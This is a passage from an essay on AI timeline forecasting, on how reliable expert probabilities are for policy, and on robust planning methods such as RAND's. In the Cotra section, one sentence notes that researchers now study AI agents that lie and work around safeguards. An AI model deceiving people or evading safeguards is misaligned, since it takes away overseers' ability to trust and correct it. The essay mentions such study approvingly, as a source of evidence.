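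Samuelson's figures put Soviet output in 1961 at about half of American output. To catch up in 23 years, it had to grow about 3% a year faster than American output, and to catch up in 36 years, about 2% faster. Even at the slower rate, the ratio would have risen from 50% to about 74% in twenty years. *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) reports that American textbooks kept the ratio constant from 1960 to 1980 while still reporting that the Soviet economy was growing faster. In this case, simply assuming that the ratio would not change would have predicted the textbooks' own later figures better than the growth model did.

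Levy and Peart blame the model's assumption that the two economies were about equally efficient. Under that assumption, the country that invested more would grow faster, and the Soviet Union invested more. Textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner described Soviet institutions in more detail, relied less on simple theory and avoided the mistake. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, suspects that political sympathy mattered more than the choice of model and would like to see a wider range of authors compared. A handful of textbooks is too small a sample to show which mattered more.

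The example supports JWS in one respect. Levy and Peart say economists had only one formal model of central planning at the time, so it was the best of its kind by default, and informal description did better. They also argue that a model without competitors is dangerous, because people who care about the discipline look for excuses when the model fails. That is a reason to be wary of any forecast defended mainly on the grounds that nobody has produced a better one. But Tarshis and Heilbroner had offered better accounts, so Samuelson's was not the best available in the broader sense that matters for decisions. These sources also don't identify a decision that anyone got wrong because of the graph.

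### "Growth in a Time of Debt"

The other example did affect decisions. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted the postwar records of 20 advanced economies by the size of their public debt. They reported that growth averaged −0.1% in years when debt was more than 90% of annual output, and about 3% or 4% in every lower category. Three years later, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) recalculated the average for the high-debt years as 2.2%, using the working spreadsheet that Reinhart and Rogoff had shared.

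The spreadsheet mistake people usually remember accounts for only a small part of the difference. A formula stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave each country the same weight however many years it had spent in the category. Only one year counted for New Zealand, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and it had as much influence on the average as 19 years of British data. Herndon and colleagues worked out how each choice affected the result.

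| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All the data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All of these together | 0.0% |
| Published figure, including a small copying error | −0.1% |

The omitted years and equal weights would still have produced an alarming number without the spreadsheet error. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, but denied that it significantly affected their central message. They pointed out that growth still fell by about one percentage point when debt passed 90%, both in the corrected averages and in the medians they had published in 2010. Pollin answered that the same errors had distorted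 those medians, and that the drop was only 0.4 points in Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrected version.

So some relationship between debt and growth remains, though it doesn't show that debt slows growth, since recessions also push debt up. The corrected table is weak evidence, but it would do no harm to a finance minister who knew how weak it was. The published figure did more harm because politicians treated it as proof. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which passed the US House of Representatives, called the finding "conclusive empirical evidence" and cited nothing else on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, who ran the British treasury, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited the work often. Nobody can say how much austerity there would have been without it. But Ryan would have had to argue for his plan on other grounds, so JWS is probably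 right that having no number would have been better than having this one.

Outsiders could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the data the pair had posted online, so the errors lasted three years. AI 2027 published its code, and titotal's critique appeared less than three months later. Open code makes it more likely that somebody will find a mistake, but readers can still give the result too much weight until then.

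### Intuition as a rival model

West replied to JWS that going with intuition is also a way to model the future. It has no privileged status, he wrote, and people can compare it with AI 2027 and may find it better. JWS had mentioned informal approaches such as acting on the best available explanation of the world, following common sense, and doing the calculation but then trusting one's gut. If West is right, these are all candidates in the fourth step of the argument, and the best forecast need not be the most mathematical one. Tarshis and Heilbroner show that an informal account can be the best available.

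Stated forecasts have a clear advantage because other people can discover when they are wrong. Levy and Peart could trace Samuelson's error across editions because he had printed his graphs. A person who privately feels that AI is a long way off can shift that feeling every year without noticing. This is a good reason to prefer written forecasts, but writing a forecast down doesn't make it accurate.

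Arepo raised a different objection. Considering any possible future takes time and money, so everyone has to ignore some. Arepo thought it reasonable to ignore those supported by neither data nor exceptionally strong theory. This is sensible for the thousands of futures that nobody has a reason to expect, but it works less well for early dates, because deciding to ignore them is itself a judgment that they are unlikely.

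Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, asked why Lifland turned his intuitions into precise probabilities. Someone who can't tell whether a chance is 10% or 40% could just say so. Ryan Greenblatt answered that precise probabilities are the right ideal, that whether to use them in practice is a messy empirical question, and that acting on one's best estimates typically works well. The argument that decisions can't wait shows that people need some expectation about the date, but not that it must be precise. A range of probabilities would be enough if every number in it led to the same choice.

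### Giving a weak forecast a small weight

People can use a doubtful forecast without adopting it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined safety reports on particle physics experiments, gives the reasoning. A calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is correct, so a reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(unsound) × P(event if unsound)

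Suppose that someone in mid-2025 wants the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Before reading any model, this person gives the event a 4% chance in each year that it has not yet happened. That is a very broad prior, with a median in 2042, and it implies about a 10% chance by the end of 2027. The time-horizon method gave about 55% as first published. If the reader thinks there is one chance in five that the method is sound, and goes back to the prior if it isn't, the answer is

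0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 10% = 19%

The corrections described earlier lowered the method's figure to about 30%. The table shows how much this change matters to readers, depending on how much they trust the method.

| Chance that the method is sound | Result with the original 55% | Result with the corrected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 12% |
| 20% | 19% | 14% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 20% |
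| 100% | 55% | 30% |

A reader who had relied completely on the method would have had to lower their estimate by 25 points when the authors found their mistakes. A reader who gave the method a one-in-five chance of being right would have lowered theirs by five. The mistakes give neither reader a reason to go below 10%, because a bad argument for an early date doesn't make that date less likely than it seemed before.

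The formula also clarifies a disagreement between West and Gregory Lewis about what titotal had established. West said he would not have been confused if titotal had concluded that 2027 was a bit less plausible than the authors thought. Lewis read the critique as showing that the work should not persuade anyone who didn't already find such an early date credible. On Lewis's reading, the weight is close to zero, so the estimate returns to the prior instead of stopping a little below 55%. Readers who began with different priors would then disagree again.

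Nobody can calculate the weight, and picking it to get a preferred answer gains nothing. But a decision often doesn't require an exact value. With the corrected figure, weights from 10% to 50% give results from 12% to 20%. Someone who would prepare at any chance above 5% would prepare at any of these weights, while someone whose threshold is 15% has to choose the weight more carefully. At a weight of 20%, starting with a prior of 1% per year instead of 4% lowers the result from 14% to 8%, while halving the weight lowers it only to 12%. A reader who gives the model little weight should therefore spend at least as much effort on the prior as on the model's faults.

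## The case that public policy needs firmer evidence than expert probabilities

A reader can give the AI 2027 model a one-in-five chance of being sound without defending that number to anyone, but a government that bans a product because of a forecast must defend its number, because the ban also binds people who would have chosen a different one. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this difference in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and object only to their use in public policy.

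One argument for requiring firmer evidence starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. The explanation matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. For example, if the government restricted open AI models, which anyone can download and run, people who benefit from them would have to give something up now because of a risk that may not be real.

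The principle is demanding, since central banks raise interest rates based on forecasts that reasonable people dispute. But those forecasts rest on decades of data, and most of the essay argues that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no comparable support. Because the essay is about extinction, its conclusions apply only partly to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability.

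### Frequencies, theory and judgment

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past events. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure, which anyone could check by repeating the sums, with modern estimates of doom from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that choosing which past events to count always takes some judgment, even in car insurance. But for extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons as remote as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Neither helps estimate whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that even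 a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

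That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The two groups gave these probabilities of AI causing human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

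Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons contained little quantitative modelling. The gap between the groups matters because a policymaker who multiplies even a 1% chance by billions of deaths will conclude that drastic measures are justified. At one chance in a million, the same calculation might justify only a modest research budget.

### Why a good record does not help with rare events

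People sometimes trust forecasters with a good track record even when they can't explain their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a track record doesn't justify this trust for very unlikely events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that, which exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold.

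The second forecaster's habit changes only about one forecast in a hundred, and always by less than a percentage point. If the floor is ε, the number of forecasts an evaluator needs to tell the two forecasters apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading probabilities. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

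The logarithmic score penalizes underestimating the chance of an unlikely event much more than overestimating it. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

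The essay leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. A commenter objected that uncertainty also applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The objection is fair, because the burden of proof may determine what a government should do by default, but it is not evidence that restrictions would backfire.

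The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) describes the same difficulty in *The problem with P(doom)*. P(doom) is shorthand for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock tests predictions by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, but this method is little use for a prediction that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Its AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks people may learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. He may be right, but an accident that kills a thousand people could have quite different causes from a loss of control that kills a billion.

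### What carries over to arrival dates

Forecasts of arrival dates do better on several of these points. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons, and others can soon score their predictions about next year's AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful" than extinction forecasts, and accept that skill at predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones.

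The probabilities are also large enough for errors to be detectable. Suppose a set of independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 10% for all of them while another says 30%. After about 40 events, the first forecaster has roughly a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the 2024 essay, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that stated probabilities make people accountable by revealing who predicts AI progress well. Her argument works for milestones but not for extinction.

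AI timeline forecasts also lack a tested theory. No theory specifies how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can automate coding, and Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of it were far apart. The forecast relies on measurements up to the present and on judgment after that. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may not extend to predicting when AI will be able to automate coding.

Dates also pose their own problem because people often disagree about what would count as arrival. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A definition that anyone can check may leave out what a government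 cares about. The automated coder milestone is closer to a real economic change, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company would rather lose all its engineers than its AI.

A correct forecast may still leave out what planners need to know. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. They could have got the total exactly right and still not have foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a labour ministry that knew the year the automated coder would arrive would still need to know which other jobs AI could do by then and how quickly employers would adopt it.

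A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe also needs more than a date:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

If everyone agrees that the chance of arrival is 30%, but their estimates of the second factor run from 1% to 50%, the product ranges from 0.3% to 15%. Better timeline forecasts would not narrow that range, so the 2024 essay's objections apply in full to the second factor. A scheme to retrain programmers doesn't depend on that factor. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a lower standard of justification for such preparations because the stakes are lower.

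### Rules of evidence and the time they take

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger from AI but has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour is some evidence under Bayes' rule. Science is similarly strict about what evidence it admits, which makes it slower than an ideal reasoner.

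In return, people who started out disagreeing can come to accept the same facts. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% chance of being true and another gives it 10%. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves them to about 3% and 25%, which are still far apart. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely moves them to about 91% and 99%. The forecasts discussed so far are the weaker sort of evidence, so people with different priors can reasonably continue to disagree after seeing them.

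Cotra also fears what governments would do under looser rules, which she guesses would be much more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. People with short timelines also have good reason to want strict standards, because officials who are allowed to act on any expert's probability can choose which expert to follow.

But strict standards of evidence take time to meet, and Cotra thinks that in the case of AI they "have a serious chance of getting us killed". Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896. Cotra estimates that a scientific consensus took about another eighty years, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate. A delay anywhere near that long would make the standards useless for AI if the milestones arrive in the 2030s.

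The example is limited because Arrhenius turned out to be right. A fair account of the harm done by slow science would also count the false speculative claims it kept out of policy. Arrhenius also lacked many of the measurements that later persuaded other scientists, so strict norms explain only part of the delay.

Her more telling example comes from AI research. METR ran a randomized trial of early-2025 AI tools and found that they seemed to make experienced open-source developers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal work without AI. The method had stopped working within about a year, and a government relying on the first result would have had outdated evidence and no equally rigorous replacement.

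Cotra still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards. Researchers can now study AI agents that lie and work around safeguards, whereas ten or fifteen years ago they could only argue about whether anyone would build agents. She expects evidence to accumulate faster as AI improves. That is plausible for evidence about how current systems behave, but less so for evidence about the chance of a catastrophe from systems that nobody has built.

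### Who bears the cost of waiting

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't share Cotra's hope. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the number is precise, and uses it to convey that the most basic debates remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

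In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that experts will not reach a consensus on AI risks. They draw the opposite conclusion, that governments should avoid restrictions that people can reasonably reject and prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong.

The two sides are protecting different people. Restricting AI when the danger isn't real harms companies, researchers, users of open models, and the patients or workers who would have benefited from better systems, while waiting when the danger is real harms everyone, including people who never used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from the state, but it doesn't cover what the state owes people when a company exposes them to a risk they could also reasonably reject. Someone who thinks governments have a duty to prevent such exposure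 will not put the whole burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

The value of waiting for better evidence depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it is twenty years away, two years of research may resolve much of the uncertainty and still leave plenty of time to act. If it is three years away, the same research would use up most of the time available. People who disagree about the date will therefore also disagree about whether asking for better evidence is cautious or risky.

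### Measures that only gather information

Narayanan and Kapoor support some government action before the evidence is in. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends "evidence-seeking policies", such as monitoring how people use AI and where it fails, and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. In November 2025 they went further in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The AI 2027 team's median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything humans can were then 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Despite this disagreement, both sides agreed that governments should require leading developers to disclose their safety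 measures, that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and after training, and that governments need enough technical expertise to follow what companies are doing.

A law that requires companies to disclose their safety practices takes away some of their freedom, even if they reject the reasons for it. But the burden is small, and the information is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so a legislator can defend the law without saying which timeline forecast is right.

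By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had replaced a fairly sharp line between restrictions and other policies with a sliding scale. The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was a normal technology, and they read his answer as support for extraordinary government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they replied that an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They do not rule out precaution, and they place voluntary pre-release evaluations of new models low on the scale because these could give defenders time to prepare.

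Their case against stronger measures also relies less on the weakness of probabilities than it did in 2024. They now emphasize that restrictions on who can obtain powerful AI would be hard to enforce, since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. People can measure that gap, so this argument comes closer to meeting their own standard than a prediction that restrictions would raise the risk of extinction. It is weaker against a general pause like the one Irving wants, which would apply to the leading companies as well as those catching up.

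The scale makes it easier to say what a measure needs. A law that requires companies to report their test results needs little agreement about the future. If the law also lets an official block a release because of those results, it becomes a restriction, and someone has to decide in advance how bad a result must be to block a release. Companies and the public could reasonably demand to know why that threshold was chosen, and a median arrival date would not explain it.

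## The case for plans that do not depend on the date

If a plan works whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, the people who adopt it don't have to agree on which year to expect. This is the attraction of the robust plans that titotal recommended, though titotal gave no examples.

Holly Elmore had made a similar argument about ten weeks earlier in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025). She wrote that a plan that has to change with every small forecast update is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place". She did give an example, which was a pause in AI development. She wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, and that a pause makes sense however fast AI is moving. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models.

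Elmore objects to how people use timeline forecasts. She had seen people treat the median date as a deadline after which nothing would count. They gave up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spent months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. She doesn't object to careful forecasts, and she exempted AI 2027 from her complaint.

Counting only the good a project does before the median date can lead someone to choose the worse project. Suppose a project does one unit of good in its first year, two in its second, three in its third and four in its fourth. There is a 50% chance that AI makes it pointless after two years, and otherwise it runs for all four. On average it does 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5 units. A quicker project does two units a year for two years and then ends, for a total of 4. Someone who stops counting at the median date, two years in, compares 3 with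 4 and switches to the quicker project.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have worked on this kind of planning for more than twenty years. They call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely the possible futures are. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners ask which present actions would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Their method, Robust Decision Making, is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions, according to Lempert (2019) in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*.

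In Robust Decision Making, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of taking the conventional approach of starting with a forecast and finding the plan that suits it best. They run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, find out what the failures have in common, change the plan and run the model again.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above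 the original estimate.

The failures occurred when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of it reaching aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of these three conditions was missing, the plan generally did fairly well. The agency could then discuss how to protect itself against that combination without first settling how likely it was, and it won support even from customers who doubted that the climate was changing.

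The agency could use a model to calculate, with some confidence, how rainfall and investment would affect costs. Nobody has a comparable model of how a research programme or a law would change what happens when AI automates most work. Analysts can test plans against many assumptions about those effects too, but the wider the range of assumptions, the fewer plans will pass.

Forecasting has a weak record, but robust planning has no long record of success either. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that robust planning tools are recent, while the policies they are used to plan play out over decades. Existing studies examine how officials use the tools and what they think of them. It is still unknown whether the resulting plans turned out well in the long run.

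### The largest regret

RAND's analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on preparing for AI. The table gives invented results for three plans, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
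| Spend everything within three years | 90 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 (80) | 80 |
| Build up staff and skills slowly | 10 (80) | 60 (0) | 100 (0) | 80 |
| Spend half now and build with the rest | 60 (30) | 55 (5) | 70 (30) | 30 |

The split plan isn't the best for any of the three dates, but it is never more than 30 units worse than the best, while either of the others could be 80 units worse. Under the minimax regret rule, which uses no probabilities, the foundation would choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, so it would split the money.

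Lempert, Popper and Bankes used a looser standard, defining a robust strategy as one with "small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Mogensen and Thorstad found no account of how small the regret has to be, and presumed that decision makers set the limit themselves. The limit can determine which plans pass for the most dates, so a foundation that wants a particular plan could probably find a limit that favours it. If the foundation accepts a regret of up to 35, the split plan passes for all three dates and each of the others passes for two. If it accepts only up to 25, the split plan passes for one date and the others still pass for two.

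### Deciding in advance when to change course

The water agency's biggest improvement came from a rule for revising its plan. Under this rule, the agency would make the same early investments but check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a preset limit, and take further steps if it had. This alone cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually combined the checks with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have prevented nearly all the failures but been much harder to carry out.

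Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend the same approach for AI in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They suggest that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider any plan that assumes a late arrival, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help or automating more than half of AI research. Governments would use different evidence for different policies. They could change job training in response to observed layoffs, for example, but would have to base security measures on what AI can do.

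The water agency could check every five years because its problem developed over decades. A sign of approaching AGI has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Lifland's median estimate for the time between the automated coder and AGI is about a year and a quarter. If a government waited for the automated coder and then took two years to pass a law, AGI would probably arrive before the law, by his estimate. The government would need an earlier sign, or it would have to do the slow work of drafting and hiring beforehand.

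Officials might also miss the sign. AI companies are in the best position to know how much of their research AI does, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figure because of competition and possible regulation. "Half of AI research" could also mean very different things depending on whether a company counts hours of work, experiments or ideas.

Sarma and colleagues write that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "of limited operational consequence", because what matters is that informed estimates have moved much closer to the present. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to prepare at all. But they concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. The difference between 2027 and 2030 is very important to an agency that needs three years to train its staff.

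### When a compromise is worse than either extreme

*The practical value of flawed models* argues that good robust plans may not exist in AI governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration right away. Someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to spend a decade building expertise in industry or a federal institution. The essay compares this to a corner solution in economics, where the best choice is at one extreme rather than in between.

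Suppose that splitting the foundation's money leaves both halves too small to achieve much, so the split plan in the table now scores 25, 30 and 30 for the three dates. Its regrets are 65, 30 and 70. Minimax regret still recommends it, because its largest regret is below 80, the largest for each extreme plan. Yet if the foundation tossed a coin between the two extreme plans, it would average 50, 50 and 60, which is better for every date. Whatever probabilities someone gives to the dates, at least one of the extreme plans beats the split on average, so the rule recommends a plan that no forecast could justify.

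Comments under Elmore's post give examples of choices that are hard to split between early and late dates. One commenter said that people who want to specialize in influencing a political party should learn to work with Republicans if the crucial decisions come before January 2029, but that for later dates Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency. Another, tlevin, added other questions that depend on timing, such as how soon philanthropists should spend their money and whether the people who make the big decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025. Elmore accepted part of this, telling a different commenter that planning an individual career is one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and that her complaint was mostly about how people choose causes to work on.

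Having to commit fully to one plan is a bigger problem for one person than for a group. A graduate can't spend the same five years in a state legislature and in a laboratory, but a large foundation can pay one person to do each. If it has enough money to fund both properly, it can prepare for both early and late arrival without asking anyone to follow a compromise plan.

Doing nothing is also a bet, as *The practical value of flawed models* argues, and it would be a bad one for the foundation. If doing nothing scores zero for every date, its regrets are 90, 60 and 100, the worst of any plan. But those numbers assume that the other plans do no harm, and some actions leave people worse off than doing nothing would. For example, titotal commented under Elmore's post that people who boldly predict a short timeline and turn out to be wrong may be ignored next time.

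A plan that doesn't depend on the date can still depend on another disputed belief. Elmore's pause makes sense for any arrival date, but only to people who already think the danger is great enough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a plan for the United States that is also meant to hold whatever course AGI takes. That plan would focus on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping future options open, and it explicitly does not try to slow AI down. A government that wants a plan that doesn't depend on the date could choose either one, so it would have to decide between them on other grounds.

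### How probabilities come back in

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a worry about RAND's method that resembles Lifland's objection to titotal, that nobody can choose a robust plan without at least a vague idea of the probabilities. A plan's failure in 120 of 200 cases can be read as a 60% chance of failure only if all 200 cases are equally likely. They note that an early measure of robustness, from 1972, counted the share of acceptable outcomes that a first decision leaves open. Ranking decisions by this measure gives the same order as assuming that every outcome is equally likely and caring only about whether it is acceptable.

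Mogensen and Thorstad think the method's defenders may have an answer. In practice, though, somebody has to choose which futures to test. If the foundation tests its plans in ten futures and AI comes late in eight of them, building slowly will look very robust. If it leaves out the possibility that AI arrives next month, it has in effect judged that too unlikely to matter. Lifland is right that a planner can't avoid judgments about likelihood, but those judgments can often be very rough.

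RAND analysts sometimes use rough probabilities. In a 2000 study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for cleaner technology. They mapped which policy was better at different probabilities that climate change would do great damage and that markets would depart from textbook assumptions. The combination was better whenever both probabilities were moderate or large, so a politician could use the result without choosing exact numbers.

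RAND did something similar in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law that committed the government to covering part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most for taxpayers: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. With almost any other assumption, the law saved money. The analysts could not predict what Congress would do, but they could identify how wrong an assumption had to be before the conclusion changed.

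### The break-even probability

The same approach works for a simple decision about AI. Suppose that preparing for early arrival gains B if AI does come early, after subtracting what the preparation costs, and loses C if it doesn't. If p is the probability of early arrival, the average result of preparing is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero, and so better than not preparing, when

p > C/(B + C)

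The right-hand side, C/(B + C), is the break-even probability. If B is 90 and C is 10, it is 10%. Suppose forecasters' estimates of p range from 15% to 60%. All of them are above 10%, so everyone should prepare despite the disagreement. If B and C are both 50, the break-even probability is 50%. Someone who believes 60% should then prepare, but someone who believes 15% should not, so the decision depends on which estimate one accepts.

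Under this formula, titotal's advice and Lifland's objection are both partly right. When the stakes are high and preparation takes few resources, a person can ignore nearly all the detail in a timelines model. But they still need to know that p is above 10%, which is the kind of vague idea Lifland had in mind.

A 1966 paper by Starr, which Lempert has cited as an inspiration, proposes a rule that does not require even this knowledge. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, the rule considers every possible probability and chooses the option that is best for the largest share of them. With B at 90 and C at 10, preparing is best for every p from 10% to 100%, so the rule recommends it. The rule treats a 95% chance of early arrival as no less credible than a 5% chance. Anyone with good reason to think that p is around 5% should ignore the rule and not prepare.

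The answer also depends on B and C, which may be as hard to estimate as the date. For example, the preparation might not work. Suppose it costs 10 whatever happens and saves 100 if AI comes early and the preparation succeeds. If it always succeeds, B is 90 and the break-even probability is 10%, so it seems worthwhile under nearly any forecast. If it succeeds half the time, B drops to 40 and the break-even probability doubles to 20%. If it succeeds one time in five, B is 10 and the break-even probability is 50%. Planners who are unsure whether a measure works may therefore learn more by testing it than by improving the forecast.

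### What a better forecast is worth

The same numbers give a limit on how much anyone should pay to learn the date. The table compares the two decisions when p is 30%.

| | B = 90, C = 10 | B = 50, C = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 10% | 50% |
| Average result of preparing | 20 | −20 |
| Best choice without knowing | Prepare | Don't prepare |
| Average result of that choice | 20 | 0 |
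| Average result if the answer is known in advance | 27 | 15 |
| Value of perfect information | 7 | 15 |

A person who knew in advance whether AI was coming early would prepare only if it was. With B at 90, they would gain an average of 0.3 × 90 = 27. Preparing without knowing already gains an average of 20, so knowing adds only 7, the average loss from unnecessary preparation. With B and C both at 50, a person who doesn't know will not prepare and gains nothing. Knowing lets them prepare in the 30% of cases where preparation helps, for an average gain of 15.

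Actual forecasts are worth less than perfect information because they only shift the probability. Suppose a year of research has a one-in-three chance of raising the estimate from 30% to 60%, and otherwise lowers it to 15%. In the 90-and-10 decision, the person prepares either way, so the research is worth nothing to them. In the 50-and-50 decision, they prepare only if the estimate rises to 60%, where preparing gains 10 units on average. That happens one time in three, so the research is worth about 3.3 units, less than a quarter of the value of perfect information.

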